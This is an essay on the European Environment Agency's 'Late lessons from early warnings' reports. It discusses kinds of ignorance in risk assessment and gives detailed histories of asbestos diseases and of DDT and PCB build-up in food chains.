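# Unforeseen harms of past technologies in the "Late lessons from early warnings" cases, and what they imply for AI

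## The two reports and what they mean by ignorance

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of chemicals, medicines and practices that governments and others regarded as harmless until evidence of damage emerged. The agency published a second volume, with twenty more case studies, in 2013. In both, it wanted to find out when somebody first warned of each harm, what the people in charge did about it, and whether they could have acted sooner.

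Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's executive director, opened the first volume with two examples of damage that will continue for decades. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, had thinned the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and would cause thousands of extra skin cancers. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral, had caused mesothelioma, a cancer that would kill many thousands of Europeans over the following fifty years. In both cases, Jiménez Beltrán wrote, "we were taken by surprise". But he ended the preface by asking why people had so often ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones, and suggested that a lack of political will had mattered more than a lack of trusted information.

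Both statements can be true if they concern different harms, and asbestos shows how. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust had injured people who breathed it. Deane's warning was about the dust in general and did not mention mesothelioma, which the agency treats as a surprise until 1959. So a government could neglect one warning about asbestos for sixty years and still not see the cancer coming. "Surprise" describes what people knew about a particular effect at a particular time, and a single substance can have several effects. (How often the warnings went unheeded is harder to say. The agency wrote "often" and "in many cases", and never gave a count.)

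### What the two volumes contain

Six of the fourteen cases of 2001 are the best known:

- asbestos;
- polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals;
- CFCs and related gases;
- diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed in pregnancy;
- tributyltin (TBT), an ingredient of paints that keep marine growth off ships' hulls;
- bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease.

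The other eight deal with overfishing, radiation, benzene, antibiotics and hormones used to promote growth in livestock, sulphur dioxide, the petrol additive MTBE, and pollution of the Great Lakes.

The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), covers the insecticide DDT, leaded petrol, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke and vinyl chloride. It ranges more widely than the first, and its twenty cases include mobile phones, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, where the harm was still in dispute or only a possibility at the time of writing. So not all of the thirty-four cases in the two volumes are proven disasters. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the second volume, David Gee, who started the project, counted five that describe precautionary action rather than delay.

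Writers often list thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, with these cases, but neither volume has a chapter on it. The 2001 introduction names it, along with lead and the Aral Sea, among the disasters that had "not been looked at". The 2013 volume includes a chapter on lead.

For the first volume the editors put four questions to every author. When did the first credible scientific warning come? What did regulators and others then do, or fail to do? What were the costs and benefits, and who bore them? What could later decision-makers learn? The question about costs and benefits proved the hardest, partly because most of the authors were technical experts and not economists. The histories are accordingly a better guide to who knew what, and when, than to whether earlier action would have been worth its price. They are also short. The editors wanted conclusions and left the detailed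 post-mortems to others, so a date in one of these chapters is a good place to begin checking. (For the second volume the agency expanded the four questions to seven.)

The European Environment Agency told readers that many of the authors had taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had carried out the first cohort study of workers exposed to it. Michael Gilbertson had spent most of his career researching pollution in the Great Lakes and pressing for a clean-up. Two of the three authors on tributyltin worked at Greenpeace's research laboratories, and Gee, Greenberg's co-author, had been a director of Friends of the Earth.

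The editors defended their choice of contributors by saying they would not have approached anyone who had not already studied the case in depth. This defence has some merit, because the contributors knew the papers and the committees at first hand. But several of them had spent years arguing that a warning was right, which gave them some reason to see the warning as clear and the officials as slow. This bias matters little for a claim that an article appeared in a certain year, which anyone can check, but it matters more for the judgement that officials should have acted on the article. The choice of cases adds to the bias, because the editors picked well-known hazards, and the first volume has no example of a harmless thing restricted by mistake.

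### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In ordinary speech, "uncertainty" covers any gap in knowledge. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter in which the editors draw twelve recommendations from the cases, divides these gaps into three kinds. Under **risk**, people know all the possible outcomes and can assign adequate probabilities to them. Under **uncertainty**, they know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis in data or theory for the probabilities. Under **ignorance**, they don't know some of the possible outcomes.

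*False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (Wynne, 2019) traced the scheme to Wynne's work of 1992 and Andy Stirling's refinement of it in 1997. Both were among the editors of the 2001 report. Wynne added that people who are ignorant in this sense do not know which questions to ask, so they cannot simply commission a study to find the answer.

In its conclusions to the first volume, the European Environment Agency attached examples, dates and a type of action to each state:

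| State | What people know | Example and dates | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Impacts and probabilities | Asbestos as a cause of respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma, from 1965 | Prevention: eliminate exposure to the dust |
| Uncertainty | Impacts but not probabilities | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance to them in humans, from 1969 | Precautionary prevention: reduce or eliminate human exposure |
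| Ignorance | Neither | CFCs and ozone damage before 1974; mesothelioma from asbestos before 1959 | Precaution: monitor over the long term, treat traits such as persistence in the environment as warnings, avoid dependence on one technology |

The table is useful because it lists asbestos twice, showing how mesothelioma passes from ignorance to risk as research accumulates. Its dates are rough, though. The years from 1959 to 1965 have no label (presumably they count as uncertainty), and lung disease and cancer share the single date of 1965, although Deane had reported injuries from the dust in 1898.

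The last column introduces the precautionary principle, which gave the first volume its subtitle. Under this principle, serious or irreversible threats to health or the environment may justify action before there is strong proof of harm. In the agency's working definition, those who apply it must also choose a strength of evidence that suits the case and weigh the pros and cons of acting against those of not acting.

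German scientists and officials developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s in response to dying forests, and treaty-makers have since adopted it in many wordings. Philosophers disagree about what sort of principle it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural for that reason, and records the objections that such principles are paralysing or unscientific. The agency's version is fairly mild, since it permits action and leaves the decision to a weighing of consequences, but ignorance makes that weighing difficult.

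### Why the usual sum leaves something out

The standard way to compare two hazards is to list what could go wrong with each, multiply the probability of every outcome by the damage it would do, and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₙDₙ

Suppose a health officer has to choose between two gases for household refrigerators (the figures are invented). The old gas is poisonous and flammable. Each year, a leak kills someone in one home out of 10,000, a loss the officer values at €1,000,000, and a fire does €50,000 of damage in one home out of 1,000. The expected loss per home is €100 + €50 = €150 a year. The new gas is neither poisonous nor flammable, and the only trouble anyone can think of is a leak that stops the refrigerator, which happens in one home out of 100 each year and costs €500. Its expected loss is €5 a year, one-thirtieth that of the old gas.

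Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the new gas is doing slow damage where nobody has thought to look, and that this damage would cost €10,000 a year for every home that uses it. This adds €1,000 to the expected loss, bringing the true figure to €1,005, so the officer has picked the wrong gas. The officer left this harm out of the calculation without ever judging it improbable, which had the same effect as counting it as zero. More research on leaks would make the one-in-100 estimate more precise but would still leave this harm out. A generous safety margin would not help either, because multiplying the probability of a leak by ten would still put the expected cost of the new gas at only €50.

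The error also favours the new gas. People have lived with the old gas for years and know most of what it does, so its list is nearly complete, while the new gas's list is short partly because the gas is new. Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, generalised this as the "incompleteness hypothesis", which holds that formal models of a decision always omit something, that their estimates will generally be too optimistic, and that the errors will be larger the less well people understand the problem. If so, anyone who simply picks the option with the highest expected benefit will tend to favour the options they understand least.

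Quiggin argues that planners who overlook unlisted outcomes will tend to be too optimistic, not just wrong. But an unlisted outcome might be a benefit, and *Late lessons* itself notes that ignorance is the source of discoveries as well as nasty surprises. Quiggin's evidence is the poor record of project appraisals, in which planners who work from a single best forecast tend to overestimate returns. Much of that record concerns troubles that planners could have listed and didn't, so it is weaker support for the claim that harms outnumber benefits among the outcomes nobody could have listed.

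Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, showed that the sum can rigorously include a line for "something nobody has thought of". In their theory, a decision-maker has a degree of belief that unknown consequences will come to light, and assigns a utility to them without being able to describe them. But that belief is inferred from the choices the person makes, so the health officer can't use the theory to decide whether to write down one in ten or one in a million.

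The repair does help to specify what ignorance rules out. The 2001 editors thought it a "virtual certainty" that some factors would lie outside any risk assessment, which is itself a high probability. But nobody in 1950 could have given a probability that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, because nobody had yet asked whether they could. Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness. They say that an agent does not control which contingencies she is aware of at a given time, and that any growth in her awareness takes her by surprise.

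### Whose ignorance, and until when

The editors use the term **institutional ignorance** for cases where relevant knowledge exists somewhere in society but does not reach the people who decide. They found it in most of the cases, and MTBE is a clear example. Refiners added MTBE to petrol as a substitute for lead, and the people who assessed it focused on engines, combustion and clean air. They essentially disregarded information, available at the time, that MTBE persists in groundwater and makes the water taste and smell bad.

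**Societal ignorance** means that nobody anywhere has the knowledge. The editors' main example is CFCs. They wrote that before 1974 nobody appreciated "the very possibility" of an ozone hole.

The two kinds of ignorance call for different responses. Better communication between specialists and officials can remedy institutional ignorance, but it doesn't help when there is no knowledge to pass on. For that case, the editors recommended research and a diversity of technologies, so that a surprise in one does less damage. Much of the record involves neither kind of ignorance. The editors listed asbestos, PCBs, sulphur dioxide and the Great Lakes as cases in which decision-makers had the warnings and effectively ignored them for short-term economic and political reasons.

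Societal ignorance is also the hardest of these conditions to establish, because one forgotten article can refute it. The editors called CFCs only "a very strong candidate" for it. Jiménez Beltrán conceded in the preface that some people might think clues were missed before 1974.

Four dates make the claim possible to check for any technology:

1. its first wide use;
2. the first evidence of any harm from it;
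3. the first published statement that the decisive harm was possible, meaning the effect that did most of the damage or did most to end the technology's use;
4. the first effective action.

The agency's question about the "first credible scientific early warning" combines the second and third dates, which is why asbestos can count both as a warning from 1898 and as a surprise until 1959. Once the two are separated, societal ignorance of the decisive harm can be claimed, at most, for the years between first use and the third date. The years between the third and fourth dates need another explanation. Either the knowledge didn't reach the people in charge, or they doubted it, or they had it and chose not to act. The third date can still make a manufacturer look less informed than it was, because a company that knew of a harm and kept its files closed leaves no publication behind.

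## Asbestos: a known lung disease and an unexpected cancer, 1898 to 1965

Asbestos causes three fatal diseases. Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs that leaves people who have breathed a lot of the dust increasingly short of breath. The other two are lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma is so rare in people who have not been exposed to asbestos that some pathologists once denied it existed. Doctors discovered the three diseases at different times, and Britain had been regulating asbestos for almost thirty years, on the basis of asbestosis alone, by the time they had good evidence for mesothelioma.

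Industrial use of asbestos began in 1879, when mining of the white form (chrysotile) started at Thetford in Quebec. Blue asbestos (crocidolite) and brown (amosite) came later, from South Africa and elsewhere. In *Asbestos*, their chapter for the agency's first volume, Gee and Greenberg say that within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from the "magic mineral". Asbestos doesn't burn and insulates well, so manufacturers used it in boiler lagging, brake linings, fireproof cloth and building board.

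| Disease | Exposure it usually takes | Time from first exposure | Good evidence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Five years or more in heavy dust | Roughly 7 to 25 years to develop fully | 1930 |
| Lung cancer | Ten years or more | 20 to 25 years | 1955 |
| Mesothelioma | Sometimes only months | About 40 years | 1960 to 1964 |

### Asbestosis and the rules of 1931

Inspectors had warned about asbestos dust since Deane's report of 1898, but the British Factory Department surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and saw no serious hazard. By 1918, North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The Department investigated again after February 1928, when a doctor described an asbestos worker who had badly scarred lungs but no tuberculosis or exposure to silica dust to explain them.

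The department gave the job to a medical inspector and an engineer. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) found definite scarring in 95 of 363 workers, or 26%. The rate rose sharply with length of service. None of the 89 people with less than five years' service had the disease, compared with about a quarter of those with five to nine years and 17 of the 21 (81%) with twenty years or more. Gee and Greenberg give 66% for the longest-serving workers, but this seems to be a slip, since 66% is the 1930 report's rate for workers in their forties.

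Even 81% may be too low, because with one exception the inspectors examined only people who were at work that day, and the sickest had already left. The overall 26% is too high, because Merewether and Price deliberately picked long-serving workers. When they corrected for this, they put the rate in the dustiest branches of the industry at a little under one in eight.

The inspectors also compared jobs and found that spinners, who worked in less dust than carders or mattress makers, fell ill later and less severely. From this they derived a target of keeping factory dust below the level found in spinning, which they believed would stop workers from developing the full disease within an average working life. They expected a great fall in asbestosis within about a decade.

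Parliament quickly passed regulations in 1931 that required factories to control dust and arranged medical checks and compensation, which no other country had done for asbestos. But the regulations covered only some manufacturing processes. To be sure that asbestos and not some other dust was to blame, Merewether and Price had restricted their examinations to people who handled it almost pure, a group of about 2,200. This was a sound way to prove the cause, but it didn't identify everyone who needed protection, and they knew that many others handled asbestos. In their report, they described insulating boilers, pipes and ships as the most important such work outside manufacturing. David Ozonoff, writing on the blog *The Pump Handle*, points out that they also expected a significant hazard there. The regulations did not protect the men who did this work, known as laggers, and lack of knowledge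 does not explain the omission. Enforcement inside the factories was also weak, with two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

### Lung cancer, from case reports to Doll

In 1935 doctors in the United States and Britain described patients who had both asbestosis and lung cancer. Such reports could not show that one disease led to the other. Pathologists are more likely to autopsy and publish unusual cases, so the combination may look more common than it is.

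German researchers were the first to be convinced of a link between asbestosis and lung cancer. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts that Nordmann and Sorge estimated in 1938 that about 12% of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer, and that they produced lung tumours in mice by making them inhale chrysotile. In 1943 the German government allowed workers who had lung cancer with asbestosis to claim compensation. Elsewhere the question stayed open. *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* (Cureton, 1948) listed recent reviewers who disagreed. One found no reliable answer in nineteen cases, while another saw a clear excess of cancers. There were few asbestos workers and few published autopsies of them.

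In 1953 Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory at Rochdale in Lancashire, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to compare deaths among its workers with the number normally expected. The company's own analyses had been reassuring, though its doctor admitted that he knew nothing about statistics. Doll studied 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of the factory. At national death rates, 15.4 of them would have died, but 39 had. Eleven had died of lung cancer, nearly fourteen times the expected 0.8. Gee and Greenberg give the risk as tenfold, and any estimate based on eleven deaths is imprecise.

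According to Greenberg (1999), in *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers*, the company's directors made determined attempts to stop Doll's paper, but Doll and the journal's editor resisted and published it in 1955. Greenberg found that legislation aimed at lung cancer took another twenty years and compensation twenty-five. Gee and Greenberg put the wait for compensation at thirty years, and say that a worker then qualified only if he also had asbestosis.

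Smoking made the delay easier to defend, because as more men smoked, it became harder to tell whether asbestos or smoking had caused a particular case of lung cancer. In later studies of asbestos workers, the risk of lung cancer was five times normal for asbestos alone, ten times for smoking alone and more than fifty times for the two together.

### Mesothelioma in the Cape

In February 1956 pathologists in Johannesburg examined the body of a 36-year-old mine labourer and found a gelatinous tumour filling the right side of his chest, with asbestosis in both lungs. Around the same time C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, was treating six patients whose lung linings were grossly thickened. Two turned out to have mesothelioma, and more cases followed.

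The doctors suspected asbestos because the first patient had it in his lungs and many of the others came from a hospital that served a mining area. But none of the patients was working in an asbestos mine. They were housewives, cattle herders, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant. So the doctors asked where each had lived and worked since childhood. The accountant, who died at thirty-five, had lived near an asbestos mill in Kuruman until he was seven and had played on the waste dumps.

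Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, described 33 cases, 32 of them with probable exposure to blue asbestos. Gee and Greenberg cite 47 cases, all but two with exposure. Those numbers come from an addendum in which Wagner and his co-authors updated the count to the end of June 1960 and claimed only a "possible" association for the 45.

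This evidence had weaknesses. There was no comparison group, and almost anybody in a mining district might have lived near asbestos. The evidence of exposure was only circumstantial for 25 of the 33 patients, and the paper described the pathology as not conclusive. The case was stronger because pathologists in Johannesburg had examined some 10,000 lungs over five years without finding another such tumour. Four of the men had also apparently never lived in the Cape asbestos district. Three of them had lagged boilers or steam pipes and one had made fireproof goods for the air force, so it was hard to blame something else in the district's soil or water.

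Two studies then settled the matter for most experts. Irving Selikoff, a New York chest physician, could not get company records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) traced 632 men who were members at the end of 1942. By the end of 1962, 255 had died, 45 of them from cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lung), compared with 6.6 expected at national rates. Four had died of mesothelioma. Selikoff and his colleagues calculated that if every man had smoked a pack a day, lung cancer deaths would have been about 3.4 times the national rate, but the actual figure was 6.8 times. The men mostly handled materials containing 2% to 20% asbestos, and did so intermittently, so their exposure was light by factory standards.

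The other study came from the London Hospital. Newhouse and Thompson (1965), in *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, started with 83 patients whose mesothelioma a pathologist had confirmed from stored tissue. They were able to piece together the histories of 76, mostly by interviewing surviving relatives at home. They asked the same questions of 76 hospital patients with other diseases, matched by sex and age. Forty of the mesothelioma patients (53%) had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the other patients. The interviewers knew which patients had mesothelioma, which may have biased the answers, but the bias would have to be large to explain the difference.

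### How the known disease hid the other one

The 1931 rules did not cover most of the London patients with the new disease. Of the 31 who had been exposed to asbestos at work, only ten had done jobs that the rules covered. Nine others had lived with an asbestos worker, and were usually wives who had washed their husbands' work clothes. Of the 36 with no exposure at work or at home, eleven had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, a much larger share than among the comparison patients. One man had made gas mask filters for two months in 1941, a job his widow had never heard of, and died in 1959.

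Merewether and Price had set their target on the assumption that harm builds up with the dust a person inhales, which is correct for asbestosis. The disease takes years of breathing thick dust, and the people exposed to that much were factory workers and laggers. Judged only by the risk of asbestosis, a woman brushing down a pair of overalls was in no danger. An inspector looking for the disease in her street would have found little or none and seen no cause for concern.

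Researchers had the same blind spot, since they went where the known disease was. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers, later called the concentration on factories and not users a "stupid mistake". It affected the rules for a long time. In 1969 Britain introduced a limit of 2 million fibres per cubic metre of factory air, and the officials who set it still left both cancers out of account. (Peto calculated that at this level one worker in ten would get asbestosis anyway.)

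But people could have reduced the toll of mesothelioma before discovering it. Gee and Greenberg argue that firm action against asbestosis would have limited the later harm. I think this must be true for laggers, because eight of the London cases were laggers or insulators, and the government had reason to protect such men from 1930.

 For families and neighbours the argument is weaker, because no factory standard measured what left the building on clothes or in the air.

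### The latency lacuna

In 1906 a London physician, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient killed by asbestos dust. He added that the disease was now less likely to occur because employers took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. People repeated this argument for most of the century. Gee and Greenberg called the problem with it the "latency lacuna" (a lacuna is a gap). When a disease takes decades to appear, the cases doctors see result from the conditions of decades ago. If conditions have improved since, people can attribute those cases to the old conditions, and no one can yet check whether the current ones are safe.

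The British dates show how it worked. The rules of 1931 took effect in factories in 1933. Take a worker hired that year. If the new conditions could still cause lung cancer, it would show after 20 to 25 years, and mesothelioma after about 40. The same sum for the later limits gives this:

| Standard | Lung cancer would show | Mesothelioma would show | Standard replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules, 1933 | 1953–58 | About 1973 | 1969 |
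| 2 million fibres per cubic metre, 1969 | 1989–94 | About 2009 | By 1984 |
| 0.5 million fibres (white asbestos), 1984 | 2004–09 | About 2024 | 1987–89, then a ban in 1999 |

In every row of the table, the government had replaced the standard before the mesothelioma results were due. Doll's study could not show how conditions in the factory in 1955 were affecting workers either, because his men had at least twenty years' service and practically all of them had started before the rules took effect. In October 1964 the Turner Brothers doctor, John Knox, and his colleagues told a conference in New York that at Rochdale "the specific occupational hazards to life" had possibly been "completely eliminated". By then the first people hired under the rules had worked there for 31 years, and anyone hired after 1944 had worked there for less than twenty.

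Total deaths among Selikoff's insulation workers also hid the danger at first. Between 1943 and 1947, 28 of them died, against 39.7 predicted from national rates, so a researcher who looked only at that total would have found asbestos workers healthier than other men. Between 1958 and 1962, 88 died, against a predicted 54.4. Selikoff and his co-authors attributed the low early death rate to selection. Men who hold down a physical job are fitter than average, they explained, but the advantage wears off in five to ten years. Even in the early period, six of the 28 had died of lung or pleural cancer, against an expected 0.8, so anyone who had separated the deaths by cause would have seen the excess in 1947.

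Murray and Knox were right that less dust meant less disease. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* (2018) reports that men born in 1940–44 died of mesothelioma before the age of fifty at a rate of 184 per million. The rate was 35 per million for men born in 1960–64, who had far fewer fibres in their lungs. Murray and Knox's mistake was to conclude that the lower dust levels were safe, when nobody had evidence for that.

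### What was ignorance and what was concealment

The agency treats the years before 1959 as a period of ignorance about mesothelioma. Its own chapter doesn't quite support this, since Gee and Greenberg mention cases associated with asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. They give no reference for the earliest, but Wagner and his co-authors cite several published cases: two from a Canadian chrysotile mine in 1952, one among the lung cancers that Doll tabulated in 1955, and three more in 1958.

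The possibility appeared in the medical literature in 1952, though only as a remark in a published discussion, so the agency's date is about seven years late. The years from 1952 to 1960 are better described as a period of uncertainty, with some institutional ignorance.

The failure to recognise mesothelioma earlier is partly excusable, because as late as 1957 some pathologists held that tumours of the pleura had always spread from elsewhere in the body. A doctor who believed this would not have recorded a mesothelioma when he saw one. The London Hospital had tissue from a patient who died of the disease in 1917 and from nine more who died before 1950, but nobody had thought to ask about their occupations.

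Industry concealment mostly concerned the other two diseases. Greenberg (2008), in *Selikoff, asbestos and "la trahison des clercs"*, drew on archives that American courts had forced companies to open. A doctor at the manufacturer Johns-Manville X-rayed 507 long-serving workers and classed 22 as having early or moderate asbestosis, yet concluded that there were no cases. Another doctor, Pedley, published the opinion that asbestosis was unlikely to matter much to public health, but told the insurance company paying him that 42 miners and millers had abnormalities. Companies also held two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice. Greenberg is partisan, but his findings come from documents, and they refute the claim that the industry's critics rely only on hindsight.

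None of his examples involves mesothelioma, and his review stops at 1950, so it can't show what companies knew later in the 1950s. The two Canadian cases of 1952 suggest that mesothelioma, the decisive harm, was not a secret. Cartier, the medical officer at the Thetford mines, published them even though he otherwise played down the dangers of asbestos, but hardly anyone noticed.

Asbestosis was a known risk that governments neglected and companies denied. Whether asbestos caused lung cancer was uncertain for about twenty years, and some firms worked to prolong that uncertainty. Until the early 1950s, people seem not to have known that asbestos could also cause mesothelioma.

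### The four dates, and the deaths since

Mesothelioma is the decisive harm. Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast from 1999 of some 250,000 cases in the European Union over 35 years, out of a total of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from all asbestos diseases. Its dates are:

1. first wide use: the 1880s and 1890s;
2. first evidence of any harm: 1898;
3. first published statement that asbestos might cause mesothelioma: 1960, with case reports from 1952;
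4. first effective action: about 1970 at the earliest, with a British ban in 1999.

The fourth date is the most debatable. The 1969 limit did not account for cancer, but British manufacturers stopped using blue asbestos during the following decade, and men who began work in the 1970s had much less fibre in their lungs than older men. Production was still growing elsewhere. South Africa's output peaked in 1977, seventeen years after Wagner's paper, according to *The Association between the Histological Subtypes of Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*.

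In 1967 *The Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to outlaw a material that could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos did prevent fires, but substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and for some by the 1940s. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace was campaigning on the subject, so the figure is best treated as an indication of scale.

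France banned asbestos in 1997, and the European Union followed in 1999 with a ban that member states had to apply by 2005. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. World production was still 2 million tonnes in 1998, much of it for use in developing countries.

Deaths from asbestos have followed its use by decades. Greenberg and Davies (1974) put definite mesotheliomas in Britain at about 120 a year and thought this might be a considerable undercount. By the mid-1990s the official estimate for mesothelioma and asbestos lung cancer together was around 3,000 deaths a year and rising. Rates in younger men have since fallen steeply, but new cases still occur in people who never worked with asbestos. *Environmental Asbestos Exposure as a Possible Pathway to Early‐Onset Pleural Mesothelioma* (Mounouchos, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-year-old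 man in London whose only plausible contact with asbestos was in Kabul and Peshawar, where he had lived as a child.

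## DDT and PCBs: build-up in food chains, 1929 to 1972

The insecticide DDT and the industrial fluids known as PCBs did much of their damage to animals far from any sprayed field or factory, whereas asbestos harmed people who had breathed it, including some who had only lived near a factory. Eagles, falcons and seals took in DDT and PCBs with their prey, at concentrations thousands of times higher than in the surrounding water, and many of them could no longer produce young.

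### Uses and early warnings

Mass production of PCBs began in 1929. They insulate well, withstand high temperatures and burn less readily than the products they replaced, so electrical firms filled transformers and capacitors with them. Manufacturers later put them in paints, sealants, plastics and carbonless copy paper.

In 1936 several employees of the Halowax Corporation in New York developed chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease, after exposure to PCBs and related compounds called chlorinated naphthalenes. Three died, and autopsies on two of them found severe liver damage. The company asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard University to investigate, and his test rats developed liver damage too. According to the European Environment Agency, Drinker presented these results in 1937 to a meeting attended by Monsanto, the American producer of PCBs, and by federal and state health officials.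 Halowax's president closed the meeting by stressing the "necessity of not creating mob hysteria on the part ...".

DDT was first made in 1873, but it had no use until the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that it killed insects. During the Second World War, Allied armies used it against the lice that carry typhus. Farmers, foresters and householders used it from 1945.

Biologists saw almost at once that DDT killed more than pests. In 1945 the British entomologist Vincent Wigglesworth warned that it also killed the insects that prey on pests, so some pests might multiply after spraying. American government scientists found dead birds, fish and amphibians after trial sprayings in the mid-1940s. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Effects of DDT and Other Insecticides on Fish and Wildlife*, a summary of its investigations in 1947, called DDT the best known of several new poisons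 with similar "potentialities for harm".

These harms appeared quickly and close to the source, and they suggested simple remedies, such as ventilating the factory or spraying less. But a low dose is safe only if it stays low, and DDT and PCBs became more concentrated as they moved up food chains.

### How the build-up works

DDT barely dissolves in water but dissolves readily in fat. When water containing a trace of it flows over a fish's gills, some of the DDT passes into the blood and from there into the fat. Animals usually get rid of foreign chemicals by converting them into something that dissolves in water and excreting it. They do this very slowly with DDT and many PCBs, because the chlorine atoms make the molecules hard to break down. Much of the DDT turns into DDE, which takes even longer to break down.

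**Bioaccumulation** is the build-up of a substance in one organism. If the fish takes in the chemical at a rate proportional to its concentration in the water, C_w, and loses it at a rate proportional to the concentration in its own body, C, then

rate of change of C = k₁C_w − k₂C

where k₁ is the uptake rate constant and k₂ the loss rate constant. At first there is little to lose, so C rises. It stops rising when losses equal intake, at which point

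C / C_w = k₁ / k₂

If each day a fish absorbs the DDT in 500 litres of water per kilogram of its weight and loses 0.5% of the DDT in its body, it ends up with 100,000 times the concentration in the water (500 ÷ 0.005). If it lost half each day, the ratio would be only 1,000. The rate of loss therefore matters as much as the rate of uptake, and it varies greatly between substances. *Organochlorine Pesticides in the Environment* (Stickel, 1968) describes an experiment in which oysters spent ten days in water containing a mixture of pesticides. They concentrated DDT 15,000 times and lindane, another chlorinated insecticide, only 60 times.

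**Biomagnification** is the rise in concentration from one step of a food chain to the next. The same reasoning applies, with food in place of water. If an animal eats a fraction f of its body weight each day, absorbs a fraction a of the chemical in its food and loses a fraction k of its load, then at the steady state

concentration in animal / concentration in food = af / k

A bird that eats a fifth of its weight each day, absorbs 80% of the chemical in its food and loses 0.5% of its stored chemical a day will eventually reach 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.005 = 32 times the concentration in its food. These figures are invented but realistic. An animal that eats such birds concentrates the chemical again, and the ratios multiply. Three steps that each raise the concentration 10 times raise it 1,000 times overall, and three steps of 30 times raise it 27,000 times.

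The build-up also takes time. If the bird loses 0.5% of the chemical each day, it needs about 139 days to reach half its final level and 460 days to reach nine-tenths. A 90-day feeding test would end with the bird at 36% of its final level, and would probably use grain or pellets that had not been through a food chain.

### Clear Lake

The best-known example comes from Clear Lake, a shallow lake about 100 miles north of San Francisco. Gnats bred there in huge numbers and annoyed visitors, although they didn't bite. In 1949 the local authorities treated the lake with DDD, a close relative of DDT that seemed less dangerous to fish, at one part of DDD to 70 million parts of water. When the gnats returned, the authorities treated the lake again in 1954 and 1957, at one part in 50 million, or 0.02 parts per million (ppm).

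Western grebes, diving birds that eat fish, began to die in the winter after the second treatment. Investigators found no infectious disease. After the third treatment they analysed the birds' fat, and then the rest of the food chain. Two Californian biologists, Hunt and Bischoff, published the measurements in 1960, and Carson (1962), in *Silent Spring*, made them famous:

| Sample | DDD (ppm) | Multiple of the dose in the water |
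|---|---|---|
| Water, intended dose | 0.02 | 1 |
| Plankton | About 5 | 250 |
| Plant-eating fish | 40–300 | 2,000–15,000 |
| Carnivorous fish, highest value | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Grebes, fat | 1,600 | 80,000 |

Nesting pairs fell from more than 1,000 before the first treatment to about 30 in 1960. The investigators found no plausible explanation other than DDD, according to the Rachel Carson Landmark Alliance's *Silent Spring’s Chapter 4 “Surface Waters and Underground Seas” Discussion and Updates*, though later researchers thought mercury in the lake might have contributed.

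The famous figure of 80,000 needs some care because it compares the fat of a bird, where nearly all the chemical collects, with the water as a whole. The plankton were analysed whole, so the rows of the table aren't directly comparable, and dividing one by the next will not give the true magnification at each step. One fish even had a higher concentration than the grebes. The choice of tissue can make a large difference. Stickel reported that herring gulls from Green Bay on Lake Michigan had 99 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products in their breast muscle and 2,441 ppm in their fat, about 25 times as much.

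The Lake Michigan samples make a better chain, provided the gulls' muscle is used:

| Sample | DDT and breakdown products (ppm) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Mud | 0.014 | – |
| Small crustaceans | 0.41 | 29 |
| Alewives (small fish) | 3.4 | 8 |
| Herring gulls, breast muscle | 99 | 29 |

The concentration was about 7,000 times higher in the gulls than in the mud. The gulls had definitely been eating the alewives, because the researchers took these fish from the gulls themselves.

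Stickel warned against attributing all of this build-up to the food chain. She wrote that the greatest concentration in water comes from a physical process, in which DDT clings to particles and sinks with them, and that mud can contain millions of times as much as the water above it. In a farm pond treated to the same 0.02 ppm as Clear Lake, plants reached up to 31 ppm within half an hour, too soon for feeding to explain it. The trout and bullheads reached 2 to 4 ppm and had much the same levels sixteen months later.

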